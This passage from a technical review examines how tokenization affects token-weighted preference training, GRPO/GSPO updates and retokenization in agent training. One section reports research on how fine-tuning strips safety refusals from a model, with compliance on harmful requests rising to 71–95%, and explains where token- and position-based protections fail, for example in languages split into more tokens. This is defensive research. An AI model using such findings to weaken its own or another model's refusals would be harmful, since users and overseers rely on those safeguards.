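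Weights that vary with a token's probability are sensitive to tokenization in another way. For example, a rule can emphasize tokens the model is unsure of by giving each token a weight of 1 − p, where p is its probability, so that the token adds −(1 − p) log p to the loss. The table applies this rule to a word with a probability of 0.25.

| Pieces | Probability of each piece | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
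| One | 0.25 | 0.75 × 1.386 = 1.04 |
| Two, equally hard | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.69 |
| Two, the second certain | 0.25 and 1 | 0.75 × 1.386 + 0 = 1.04 |
| Four, equally hard | 0.71 each | 4 × 0.29 × 0.347 = 0.41 |

The unweighted loss is 1.39 in every row. The weighted loss depends on how the uncertainty is spread over the pieces, and the number of pieces doesn't matter by itself. Each piece is at least as probable as the whole word, so its weight is no larger than the whole word's. Cutting a word can therefore lower this loss but never raise it. Giving more weight to probable tokens has the opposite effect. With a weight of p, the loss is 0.35 for one piece and 0.69 for two equally probable pieces.

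Most ordinary English words are like the third row, because the first piece often identifies the word. The loss should fall more for words that begin with a piece many other words share, and for text in scripts or languages that the tokenizer cuts into single letters or bytes.

*TAB-PO* uses an all-or-nothing version of this rule. The method is for extracting structured records from text, where the chosen and rejected outputs may differ by a single label among hundreds of identical brackets and field names. DPO can widen the margin on such a pair while making the correct label less probable, as long as the wrong label's probability falls further. TAB-PO therefore adds a cross-entropy term, averaged over the tokens of the chosen output whose probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the word in the table gets this extra training if it is one token, but not if it is split into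 two tokens with probability 0.5 each, because both are above the threshold.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, add weights to TDPO and take them from two other models, one that leans towards good answers and one that leans towards bad ones. In their best version, they make the first by ordinary DPO and the second by DPO with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. A token in a chosen answer has the weight

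w = exp( log [P_good(token) ÷ P_bad(token)] ),

with the log-ratio limited to between −0.5 and 1.5. For rejected answers the sign of the exponent is reversed. Suppose a word is e² times, or about 7.4 times, as probable under the good model as under the bad one. As a single token, its log-ratio of 2 is cut to 1.5 and its weight is 4.5. As two pieces with log-ratios of 1, each has a weight of 2.7, and as four pieces with log-ratios of 0.5, each has 1.6. If the first piece carries the whole difference, that piece has a weight of 4.5 and the others have 1. The method is good at finding words that one kind of answer uses and the other doesn't, provided that the evidence falls on a single token.

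In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a milder formula. They train a model with DPO and use β times its log-ratio for each token as that token's reward r. They then train again, weighting each token by 1 + αr in chosen answers and 1 − αr in rejected ones. If a word in a chosen answer has a total reward R and a total log-ratio Q, it contributes Q + αRQ as a single token and Q + αRQ ÷ k when the tokenizer cuts it into k equal pieces. The first term is plain DPO and does not depend on k, so finer cutting moves the method towards DPO. The weights are also close to 1. With α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and a log-ratio of 2, the weight is 1.1 for the whole word and 1.05 for each half, so segmentation should matter much less than in TIS-DPO.

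### Weights that depend on other tokens

A token's weight can also depend on the token at the same position in the other answer. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, TBPO, compares the chosen answer's first token with the rejected answer's first token, then the second with the second, and so on. It corrects for the different text before each token and averages over the length of the shorter answer. The table shows how TBPO pairs the tokens of "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" when a tokenizer splits "Canberra" in two.

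| Position | Rejected | Chosen, "Canberra" whole | Chosen, "Canberra" cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney | Canberra | Can |
| 2 | is | is | berra |
| 3 | the | the | is |
| 4 | capital | capital | the |
| 5 | | | capital |

If "Canberra" is a single token, the comparison isolates the one word that differs. If it is split, no word lines up with its counterpart, and the last word of the chosen answer is left out because the average stops at position 4. In longer answers with different wording, tokens line up only by chance, so a shift of one position probably changes little. The pairing matters most in near-identical answers, which are also the ones that an extra token disrupts.

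PORT pairs tokens by position as well. Its purpose is to limit the damage from preference labels that annotators got wrong. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by probability, from 0 to 1, and sets

w = 1.5 × exp( −0.3 × [rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token] ),

so a pair of tokens counts for less when the model finds the rejected token more likely than the chosen one. The weights stay between 1.11 and 2.02. Because they depend on ranks, a change in how one answer is cut can affect all the others in the batch. If a third of a batch's tokens were near-certain word endings, those tokens would fill the top third of the ranking and squeeze the rest into the lower two-thirds.

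Li and colleagues' method, OTPO, matches tokens by meaning. It compares the vectors that the model's last layer produces for each token, and uses optimal transport to find how to move weight from one answer's tokens to the other's with the least total movement. Tokens with a close counterpart in the other answer get more weight, on the reasoning that two answers to a question are most likely to share the parts that address it. TAB-PO assumes nearly the opposite, that shared tokens are mostly structure and the differences matter. Both views can be right for their own data, since Li and colleagues work with free-form answers and TAB-PO with records in a fixed format.

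OTPO also scales the weights so that each answer's total equals the number of tokens in the shorter answer. This scaling seems to account for most of OTPO's gain over DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, DPO won 48.1% of comparisons and OTPO won 53.4%. A simpler version with the same totals but equal weights within each answer won 52.6%. It multiplies the longer answer's summed log-ratio by the ratio of the shorter token count to the longer. For two answers in ordinary prose, a new tokenizer barely changes that ratio, so this scaling is safer than dividing each answer's summed log-ratio by its own length.

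LDDPO, one of the methods that Li and colleagues compare with theirs, is a pure position rule. When the shorter answer has n tokens, LDDPO gives full weight to the first n tokens of each answer and reduced weight to the rest of the longer one. If the tokenizer splits the beginning of the longer answer into more tokens, the reduced weight starts at an earlier word.

### Do the gains survive a change of tokenizer?

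All these methods beat DPO in at least some of their published tests. The table gives one result for each method, but the rows can't be compared because they use different tests.

| Method | Model and measure | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | Llama 3 8B, average of six ability tests | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| TBPO | Same | 66.2 | 70.5 |
| TIS-DPO | Llama 2 7B, share of answers that a safety classifier accepts | 74.4% | 96.7% |
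| TGDPO | Llama 3 8B, win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| OTPO | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 48.1% | 53.4% |
| TAB-PO | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 for relations between scientific terms | 51.1 | 56.6 |
| PORT | Llama 2 7B, win rate with 30% of labels flipped | 56.8% | 67.6% |

TDPO's advantage isn't stable. With Mistral 7B, Nguyen and colleagues measured an average of 58.4 for TDPO and 59.3 for DPO.

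The large gain for TIS-DPO seems to come from its weights. When Liu and colleagues set them all to 1, the share of safe answers fell to 74.9%, about the same as for DPO. Random weights lowered it to 21%, but this is a poor test of whether it matters which tokens get the weight. The random weights ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, so a quarter would be negative if they were drawn uniformly, and a negative weight trains the model in the wrong direction. The version of TIS-DPO that made its two models by prompting alone, with instructions to be harmless or harmful, reached only 75.9%.

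The papers on the six newer methods each use at least two model families, such as Llama and Qwen, which usually have different tokenizers. This is some evidence that the methods don't depend on one particular vocabulary. But the families also differ in size, training data and other ways, and none of the main experiments tests one model with two tokenizations of the same text. For example, PORT beat the best competing method by 2.8 points with Llama 2 7B but trailed it by 0.2 points with Qwen3 4B. Its paper suggests that Llama 2 is more prone to memorizing wrong labels, but the experiment can't rule out that the tokenizers also contributed.

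### Where the prompt ends and the answer begins

Nearly every fine-tuning program uses a mask that gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 and answer tokens a weight of 1, because developers want the model to learn the answer and not the request. Separating the two can be difficult because a single token can contain both the end of the prompt and the start of the answer, even when the boundary is clear to anyone reading the text.

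Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer:" and a space, and the answer is "Paris". Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so the result depends on whether the program encodes the two parts separately or together:

| Encoding | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Prompt alone | Answer / : / ␣ |
| Answer alone | Paris |
| Both together | Answer / : / ␣Paris |

A common way to build the mask is to encode the prompt alone, count its tokens, and mask that many at the start of the full sequence. Here the prompt and the full sequence both have three tokens, so the program would mask all three and the model would learn nothing from the example. With a longer answer, the model would miss only the first word, but that word may be the one that matters in a refusal or a yes-or-no answer.

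Encoding the parts separately and joining the results prevents any token from crossing the border. However, the model then trains on "␣" followed by "Paris", a non-canonical sequence, so part of the loss comes from the unusual split. If a user later types the same prompt without the final space, the model has to produce "␣Paris", a token it was not trained to produce there.

In TAB-PO's formulas, the supervised stage encodes the prompt and the answer together, while the preference stage encodes the answer alone. If the software follows the formulas, the first token of an answer could differ between the two stages. The effect on the preference loss should be small, because the reference model scores the same tokens and both records usually begin with the same bracket.

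The problem mostly doesn't affect chat models, because a special token marks the start of the assistant's turn and ordinary merges can't cross it. It is more likely to affect developers who fine-tune on plain text, or who write the first few words of the answer themselves and train the model on the rest.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, and called this shallow safety alignment. A model will probably refuse after writing "I cannot" and comply after writing "Sure, here is", so training can produce refusals by changing only the opening. But later fine-tuning can undo this change just as easily.

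Qi and colleagues' remedy, constrained fine-tuning, is a position rule. It limits how far each token's probability may move from that of the original safe model, strictly for about the first five tokens and loosely after that. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 4,500 mathematics problems and 500 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 2% to 71% on one test set, StrongREJECT, and from 7% to 95% on another, HarmBench. With the position rule, the share was only 11% on StrongREJECT but still 80% on HarmBench. Mathematics accuracy was also much lower with the rule, at 56% instead of 82%.

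Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, selects tokens by identity. They collected a safe model's answers to harmful questions and measured how much more probable each vocabulary entry was under that model than before its alignment training. They kept the 50 entries with the largest average difference. The top ten are "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". During later fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the model's relative probabilities for these 50 entries close to the safe model's, giving more weight to entries with larger differences. With PACT, the model answered 9% of the harmful requests on StrongREJECT and 30% on HarmBench, and its accuracy in mathematics was 81%.

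To test whether the 50 entries matter, Wang and colleagues changed the entries' scores directly in the model without alignment training, which answered 33.5% of harmful requests. Boosting the entries cut this to 0.5%, while boosting 50 random entries left it at 35%. Unsurprisingly, a model pushed towards "I", "cannot" and "assistant" at every step will refuse, so this shows that the entries are sufficient for a refusal, but not that they are necessary. Blocking them completely raised the figure only to 41.5%, so the model still avoided complying with most harmful requests without using them.

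The choice of entries also explains only part of PACT's success. In a test on news classification, the model answered 73% of HarmBench requests when the penalty covered the whole vocabulary and 69% when it covered only the 50 entries. Giving the entries different weights lowered this to 51.5%. The largest drop, to 10.5%, came when Wang and colleagues mixed the safe model's predictions with predictions it made without seeing the harmful request.

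Both kinds of rule refer to tokens, so both would select something different if the tokenizer split refusals differently. PACT's list contains English words that happen to be single tokens. In a language where the word for "cannot" takes three tokens, the list would have to include all three fragments. These may also occur in many harmless words, which the penalty would then restrict too. A list made from English refusals might contain none of the fragments.

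A position rule that protects a fixed number of tokens covers less text when the tokenizer splits words into more pieces. Five tokens cover about 4.6 words at a fertility of 1.09 tokens per word, and about 2.0 words at 2.49, a rate more typical of languages such as Somali that tokenizers split finely. Both fertilities come from prompts. Refusals repeat a few common words, which may take fewer tokens, so the real gap could be smaller.

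An English refusal that begins "I cannot help with" is already clear after two words, "I cannot". Some other languages put the negation later. In the German refusal "Ich kann Ihnen dabei nicht helfen", "nicht" (not) is the fifth word, so a five-token rule just reaches it if every word is one token. In a language with the same word order and 2.49 tokens per word, the rule would protect only the equivalent of "Ich kann" (I can), which is also how a helpful answer begins. The rule would keep the model close to the original on "I can", but fine-tuning would be nearly free to change whether "not" follows.

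A longer window might solve this with little loss of safety. PACT relies most on predictions made without the request at the start of an answer, then reduces their influence after a set number of tokens. Wang and colleagues found that safety was about equally good for any setting from 8 to 128 tokens. At 2.49 tokens per word, 8 tokens hold about three words and 128 hold about fifty, which should be enough to include the "not" in almost any language.

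## How far does re-cutting a response move a reinforcement-learning update?

In supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the training program receives answers as text and encodes them as tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates each answer as a token sequence, and the loss should use exactly that sequence. Software that stores only the text and encodes it again may produce a different sequence, as in the earlier example of "The", which can change the update but not the reward.

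### Where tokens enter GRPO and GSPO

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of G answers to a request q from the current model, P_old. If answer i gets the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one answer in a group of four is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

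Programs usually take several steps on the same batch, so the model in training, P, soon differs from P_old. GRPO tracks the difference with an importance ratio for each token,

wᵢⱼ = P(tⱼ | q, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁) ÷ P_old(tⱼ | q, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁),

and maximizes

(1 ÷ G) Σᵢ (1 ÷ nᵢ) Σⱼ min( wᵢⱼ Aᵢ, clip(wᵢⱼ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ),

often with a KL penalty subtracted. With ε = 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. Once a token in a good answer passes 1.2, its term is constant and the gradient stops pushing it up. The same happens to a token in a bad answer once it falls below 0.8.

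Clipping makes the update depend on where the token boundaries fall. Suppose training has made a word in a good answer 1.32 times as probable as it was under P_old. If the word is one token, GRPO clips its ratio at 1.2 and stops pushing it up. If the word is two pieces with ratios of 1.15 each, neither reaches the limit and GRPO keeps pushing both up, even though the word's probability has risen by the same factor (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32). A word in two pieces can become 1.44 times as probable before clipping stops both pieces, and a word in four pieces can become 2.07 times as probable before clipping stops all four. Splitting a word can also cause clipping. A word with a ratio of 1.17 is under the limit as one token, but if its pieces have ratios of 1.3 and 0.9, GRPO clips the first piece. None of this affects the first step after sampling, when P equals P_old and every ratio is 1.

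Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the ratio should apply to the same unit as the reward, which is the whole answer. Each token's ratio rests on a single sample from the model's prediction at that position, so they see it as a source of noise that builds up over long answers. Their method, GSPO, gives each answer one ratio,

sᵢ = [P(yᵢ | q) ÷ P_old(yᵢ | q)]^(1 ÷ nᵢ),

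and clips whole answers. The boundaries inside an answer no longer matter, because the log-probabilities telescope. The token count still does, through the root. Without the root, a few tokens could swing the ratio of a long answer, and answers of different lengths would need different limits.

Zheng and colleagues allowed ratios from 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO. If a good answer of 100 tokens becomes 1.05 times as probable, its ratio is about 1.0005, which is above the limit, so GSPO clips the whole answer. If another tokenizer cuts the same answer into 230 tokens, the same increase in probability gives a ratio of about 1.0002, and the whole answer stays in training.

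| Part of the objective | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Depends on the text's reward | Depends on the text's reward |
| Importance ratio | One per token | One per answer, with the token count in the root |
| Clipping | Each token separately | Whole answer, but the token count affects when |
| Averaging | Divides by the answer's token count | The root puts the same division into the gradient |

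### Measuring one update

These formulas show where tokenization can enter, but not how strongly a network responds to it. Dong and Qin measured the response for single updates, as follows:

1. Sample eight answers to each problem, score them, and train the model briefly on some of them to get a starting checkpoint.
2. From the checkpoint, compute an update on a batch of eight answers, using the tokens as the model sampled them.
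3. Go back to the checkpoint and compute an update on the same eight answers after splitting some tokens in two, such as "The" into "T" and "he".
4. Go back again and compute an update on a different batch of answers with their original tokens.

The text, rewards and advantages are identical in steps 2 and 3. Each update consists of four steps of AdamW, a standard optimizer. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes that two updates make to the model's parameters, the distance between them is

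c = ‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖ ÷ average of ‖Δ₁‖ and ‖Δ₂‖,

and the main result is the ratio

R = (mean c after splitting tokens) ÷ (mean c after changing the batch).

R is 0 if splitting tokens makes no difference to the update, and 1 if splitting them moves the update as far as a new batch of data does.

Dong and Qin trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to add three-digit numbers. Splitting one random token per answer, or about one token in 25, gave R = 0.556. The split left the visible text unchanged but moved the update more than half as far as a new batch did. This is a demanding comparison because a new batch changes the update a great deal. Updates on two batches had an average cosine similarity of only 0.31, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

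The loss in this experiment was the advantage times the summed log-probability, with no clipping or division by length. This sum has value invariance when two models give the text the same probability, but here one network scored both versions. It was pretrained almost entirely on canonical text, so it should assign a low probability to "T" followed by "he". Part of the displacement therefore probably comes from training the network to write an unusual split, and R might be different if it were measured with two models, each pretrained with its own tokenizer.

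R rose with the share of tokens split in all four models.

| Model | 3% of tokens split | 10% | About a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The effect doesn't seem to shrink as models get larger, since the smallest of the three Qwen models had the lowest values. Llama's values were also lower, but it differs from Qwen in everything else as well as vocabulary, so they are weak evidence about the effect of vocabulary. R also rose with the share of split tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, though R was slightly lower there than on addition.

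Which token gets split matters too. Splitting the first splittable token in each answer gave R = 0.715, while splitting the last gave 0.433. Dong and Qin estimate that matching the effect of splitting the first token would take 2.3 times as many random splits. Early splits still had a different effect from late ones when they compared answers with the same share of tokens after the first split, so the difference probably isn't only because an early split changes the context for more of the answer. The first and last tokens are also different words, so position may not be the whole cause. If the result holds beyond arithmetic, it would matter for refusals, because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens.

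### Does the effect depend on the training method?

Most of these runs used LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. Training all the parameters lowered the average R from 0.764 to 0.511. The optimizer also accounts for some of the effect. AdamW's first step moves each parameter by about the same amount however small its gradient is, which can magnify a small edit. When Dong and Qin compared the raw gradients instead, R for one random split fell from 0.556 to 0.426, but the gap between early and late splits grew, with the first token mattering 2.3 times as much as the last, up from 1.65.

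They also tried five objectives. The table gives the distance c between the original update and the split update, averaged over six split fractions. For scale, two updates of equal length in unrelated directions have c = 1.41.

| Objective | LoRA | All parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage × summed log-probability, no ratio | 0.883 | 0.697 |
| One ratio per answer, with the root, as in GSPO | 0.950 | 0.767 |
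| One ratio per token, averaged, as in GRPO | 0.956 | 0.870 |
| One ratio per token, summed | 0.958 | 0.870 |
| One ratio per answer, without the root | 0.972 | 0.708 |

Moving from tokens to whole answers helped somewhat when all the parameters were trained, but hardly at all with LoRA. On the first of the four steps, every ratio is 1, so the five objectives have only two distinct gradients, one for the sum and one for the average. An experiment with older data and more steps would be a stronger test of clipping.

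A large displacement might still do no harm if its direction were random each time, because it would average out over many batches. Dong and Qin tested this by measuring how well the displacements from different batches lined up. Their score is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. With LoRA, it rose from 0.026 when 3% of tokens were split to 0.145 when a third were. Splitting only the first splittable token gave 0.160. The displacements from changing the batch scored 0.009.

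These scores are low but not negligible. At 0.145, the shared part of the displacement outweighs the random part after about eight batches, and at 0.026 after about 40. Those numbers are for batches at a single checkpoint, and apply to a whole training run only if the shared direction persists as the model changes. Dong and Qin found a shared direction at each of three checkpoints, but didn't check whether it was the same one. Larger batches should also make retokenization matter more, since they average out the noise between batches but not the shared direction. They calculate that R for one random split would double at about 650 answers per batch, but haven't tested this.

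### Why no choice of weights makes the steps agree

Dong and Qin's theorem about the texts *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* explains why a sixth objective probably wouldn't solve the problem. The model that treats each whole text as a token has a single table of probabilities, while the tables of the model that treats each letter as a token form a small tree.

| Model | Table | Probabilities | Changed by training on *ab*? |
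|---|---|---|---|
| Whole texts | All texts | *aa* 0.2, *ab* 0.3, *ba* 0.4, *bb* 0.1 | Yes |
| Letters | First letter | *a* 0.5, *b* 0.5 | Yes |
| Letters | After *a* | *a* 0.4, *b* 0.6 | Yes |
| Letters | After *b* | *a* 0.8, *b* 0.2 | No |

A gradient step on *ab* with weight λ raises the score of *ab* in the first table and lowers each other score by λ times that text's probability. Therefore

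change in log [P(*ba*) ÷ P(*bb*)] = λ × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.3λ.

In the letter model this ratio stays fixed, so the models can agree only if λ is zero. The whole-text model then doesn't move, so the letter model can't move either. A nonzero weight on the first letter would change how often texts start with *a*, and a nonzero weight on the second would change how often *b* follows *a*, so both weights must also be zero.

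The argument holds only if *ba* and *bb* have different probabilities. If all four texts each have probability 0.25, a whole-text step with weight 1 matches a letter step with weights of 0.62 on the first letter and 1 on the second. But a rule for choosing weights has to work from any starting point, and Dong and Qin prove that the only such rule that varies smoothly with the probabilities is one that never updates anything.

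They also assume that every text has a positive probability and that the step uses the full gradient, which lowers the scores of tokens that weren't sampled. If a step only raised the scores of sampled tokens, suitable weights could make the two models agree in this example, at least for small steps. The theorem also needs separate tables, which neural networks don't have, so it doesn't prove that two networks must disagree. The evidence about networks comes from the experiments.

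### How much real software changes

In their experiments, Dong and Qin chose how many tokens to split. To measure how many change in practice, they sampled 2,048 answers from each of the four models in each of three settings, then decoded and re-encoded them. Re-encoding affected Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K most, changing 4.1% of answers without a chat format and 5.2% with one. In every other setting, at most 0.39% of answers changed. Even in the worst setting, only 0.08% of tokens differed, whereas the experiments split at least 3%.

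Re-encoding also mostly joined tokens rather than splitting them. Of the 274 stretches of text that differed, it joined tokens in 201, moved a boundary in 65 and split tokens in 8. There were too few places to join tokens for a proper test of joining, so R for splitting is only a rough guide to the effect of joining.

In a preregistered experiment, Dong and Qin tested whether splitting tokens affects the finished model by training 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. Both models in a pair trained on the same fixed set of answers, but one used the original tokens and the other had 10% of the tokens split. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of the 18 pairs, and a result this lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 3.8.

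The registered plan gives a clearer result because it excludes any pair in which the model trained on original tokens finishes below 10% accuracy. Without the two pairs this removes, the original tokens lead by 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. By the plan's criterion, splitting tokens therefore lowers accuracy. But Dong and Qin put the result for all 18 pairs first, because the exclusion rule removes pairs where the original tokens did badly but not pairs where only the split tokens did. The split version had won both excluded pairs. Dong and Qin are right to distrust the rule, even though they wrote it. Departing from a registered plan is usually suspect because researchers can use it to pick the more striking result, but they picked the weaker one.

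Training is also noisy. In 16 control pairs that differed only in data order, the gap in final accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Runs with 10% of tokens split, more than 100 times the highest share in the audit, led by 1.6 points. This suggests that plain re-encoding does little harm when a model writes one short answer. The training runs took only one step per batch, so they didn't test clipping.

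### Agents that read back their own text

An agent works over many turns, calling tools such as a calculator or a command line and reading the results. After each turn, software must decode the model's tokens to check for a tool call. As Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes, the natural way to write this loop is to store the conversation as a list of text messages, then re-encode the whole list before each turn and again for training. Training then computes the loss on tokens the model may never have sampled.

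vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* lists three causes of this problem:

- **Different tokens for the same text.** The model writes "HAVING" as H and AVING, but the encoder produces HAV and ING.
- **Rewritten tool calls.** Software parses a tool call into structured data, then writes it out again with different spacing. Some parsers also repair broken syntax, which hides the model's mistakes from training.
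- **Different chat templates.** A chat template is a script that turns a list of messages into one text, with markers for each speaker. The sampling software and the training software may use different templates for the same model.

Only the first cause is retokenization in the strict sense. When Dong and Qin parsed and rewrote nine tool calls, the text changed every time, and reapplying a chat template changed the text in four of six conversations. Their values of R therefore don't cover the other two causes, whose effects could be larger.

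A changed token also changes the context for every token after it. An importance ratio can't correct for this, because it compares two probabilities of the same token given the same preceding tokens, and here the sampler and the trainer have different token sequences.

The remedy is to keep the sampled tokens, a rule known as token-in, token-out. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) defines it as a requirement that all the tokens up to the end of one turn reappear unchanged at the start of the next turn's prompt. In Hugging Face's version, the software does the following:

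1. It keeps one growing list of token IDs, the numbers that identify vocabulary entries.
2. When the model writes something, the software appends exactly those IDs, with a loss mask of 1.
3. It decodes a copy to look for a tool call, runs the tool, and never encodes that copy again.
4. It encodes only the tool's result and the markers around it, and appends them with a mask of 0.

The software builds the mask as the list grows, so it doesn't have to identify the model's tokens afterwards. Step 4 needs a chat template that keeps earlier tokens unchanged when a tool result is added. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and 18 had such a template. The exception was Qwen3, whose template puts an empty reasoning block in the last assistant turn and removes it once another message follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

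Some models need other small repairs. GLM-4.7 ends its turn by writing the marker that opens the next speaker's turn, and sometimes writes the marker for the wrong speaker. The software LMSYS describes replaces that marker with the right one and sets the replacement's mask to 0, so the model isn't trained on a token it didn't write.

*ProRL Agent* (2026) and *Polar* (2026) also keep the sampled IDs. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did the same for a 122-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks on a command line. The model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so they also recorded those choices during sampling and repeated them in training. Together, the two measures cut the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities from 0.021 to 0.013. Yang, Shi and colleagues don't report how much of this reduction came from keeping the IDs alone.

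### When an agent's history is rewritten

Many agents change their conversation history during a task. A coding agent that is running out of context space may replace dozens of turns with a short summary, and some chat templates delete earlier reasoning. The model then continues from a history that differs from the original, so no single sampled sequence covers the whole task.

Hugging Face's solution is to find the last point where the history changed and treat everything before it as a prompt, with a mask of 0, so the model trains only on the tokens after that point. This keeps the loss correct but can discard most of the data, leaving a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

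Developers can avoid this in two other ways. One is to turn off the deletion of old reasoning during training, as LMSYS does, though this doesn't help an agent that has filled its context window. The other is to make each turn a separate training example, with the history the model saw when it generated that turn. Every sampled token can then be used for training, but the trainer has to process the history again for each turn. LMSYS estimates that this takes about ten times as much computation for a typical programming task of 30 to 50 turns.

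Keeping the sampled tokens ensures that the model learns from what it did, but the loss still depends on how the text is split into tokens. If the model writes "The" as "T" and "he" in an answer with a high reward, training makes that split more likely.

### How often do models write non-canonical tokens?

The audit covered answers of at most 200 tokens, while Yang and colleagues' agent writes roughly 10,000 tokens per task. At the audit's highest rate, re-encoding would change about eight of those. The true number could be higher, because *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, a forum post with preliminary experiments, reports that the chance of non-canonical output rises with length. Each non-canonical token multiplied the odds that the next word would also be non-canonical by 1.9 to 3.2. For Olmo-7B, the factor was 2.6 for the next word or two and 1.35 thirty to sixty words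 later. When half the words in a prompt were non-canonical, models wrote non-canonical tokens 8 to 17 times as often as usual.

Because of this feedback, the trainer may compute a quite different probability for an unusual token after re-encoding. Replacing the agent's earlier unusual tokens with canonical ones removes the context that made that token likely.

Rates also vary by language. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, gave several commercial and open models the same short tasks 100 times and looked for identical answers with different token counts. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, translated a sentence into the same German text with 26 tokens once and 28 another time. Where counts differed, the longest version of a German text had up to 15% more tokens than the shortest. In Turkish and Swahili, one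 OpenAI model produced the same text with different token counts for at least 7% of prompts. By contrast, fewer than 1% of a Gemini model's outputs were non-canonical.

Models still rarely produce non-canonical output. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that a text's canonical sequence usually has nearly as much probability as all of its tokenizations together. Chatzi and colleagues propose preventing non-canonical output by letting the model sample only tokens that keep the sequence canonical, and report similar quality and speed. Re-encoding unchanged text would then return the sampled tokens, but rewritten tool calls would still cause drift. The trainer would also have to apply the same restriction for its probabilities to match the sampler's.

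### Credit for tokens and credit for steps

Even with the right tokens, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistaken step in a correct solution. A finer method can estimate V(h), the chance that the model reaches a correct answer if it continues from the partial answer h. The credit for a piece of text is then V after the piece minus V before it.

He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, point out that credit per token depends on how the text is cut, while credit per reasoning step does not. Suppose a step raises the chance of success, V, from 0.40 to 0.52. One tokenizer might divide the step into four tokens worth 0.03 each, and another into two tokens worth 0.10 and 0.02. Either way, the intermediate values cancel and the step is worth 0.12. This assumes that V at each end of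 the step is the same under both tokenizations. In practice it is only approximately the same, because a network may continue differently from two tokenizations of the same text.

Steps are also cheaper to evaluate. V has to be estimated by letting the model finish the answer many times and counting successes. To tell whether a credit of size Δ is positive or negative, with an error probability of at most α, it is enough to sample

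N = (2 ÷ Δ²) × log(2 ÷ α)

continuations from each end. With α = 0.05, that is about 510 for the whole step and 8,200 for a token worth 0.03. There are also four tokens to evaluate instead of one step, so the total is 64 times as large. The penalty is smaller if most of the credit falls on one token.

Step-level credit still takes a lot of compute to estimate. He and Li used 11.52 million continuations to evaluate 30,000 steps, both as the model wrote them and with a stronger model's replacements. For training, they use less compute by measuring how much each step raises the model's probability of the known correct answer. This measure correlates only weakly with the real credit, at 0.25 on successful answers and 0.21 on failed ones. It also averages over the tokens of the correct answer, so it depends on the tokenizer again.

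Assigning credit by step also requires a rule for where each step begins. He and Li tell the model to write numbered headings and use those as boundaries. Qwen3-1.7B used them in 99.6% of answers, but a small Gemma 4 model did so in only 75.4%, so He and Li added other rules for the rest. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids headings by ending a segment after a fixed number of tokens, or after a fixed number of low-probability tokens. This method beat GRPO by 6 to 12 percentage points on GSM8K, which shows that finer credit can help a great deal. But both rules would place the boundaries elsewhere if the tokenizer split the text differently.

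In He and Li's method, step boundaries come from the text, and every token in a step gets the same weight on successful answers. A sum over tokens with these weights would come close to value invariance. But their loss divides by the number of tokens in the answer, so splitting one step's words into more tokens weakens the training signal from all the other steps.

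## What do safety-trained models do with tokens and prompts that training barely covered?

A token-level loss constrains a model's predictions only on the token sequences in its training data. The model's behavior on other sequences depends on how well that training carries over. An input can be unfamiliar because it contains a token that rarely appears in the data, or because ordinary text is split into tokens in a way that never appears there, such as "T" and "he" for "The".

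### What training does to a token that never occurs

Each vocabulary entry v has an input embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up when v appears in the text. It also has an output vector uᵥ, which the model uses to predict v. The network condenses the text so far into a vector h, gives v the score uᵥ · h, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵥ = exp(uᵥ · h) ÷ (sum of exp(u · h) over the whole vocabulary).

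Suppose the next token in the data is t. With h held fixed, one step of size η on the cross-entropy loss −log pₜ changes the output vectors so that, in this context,

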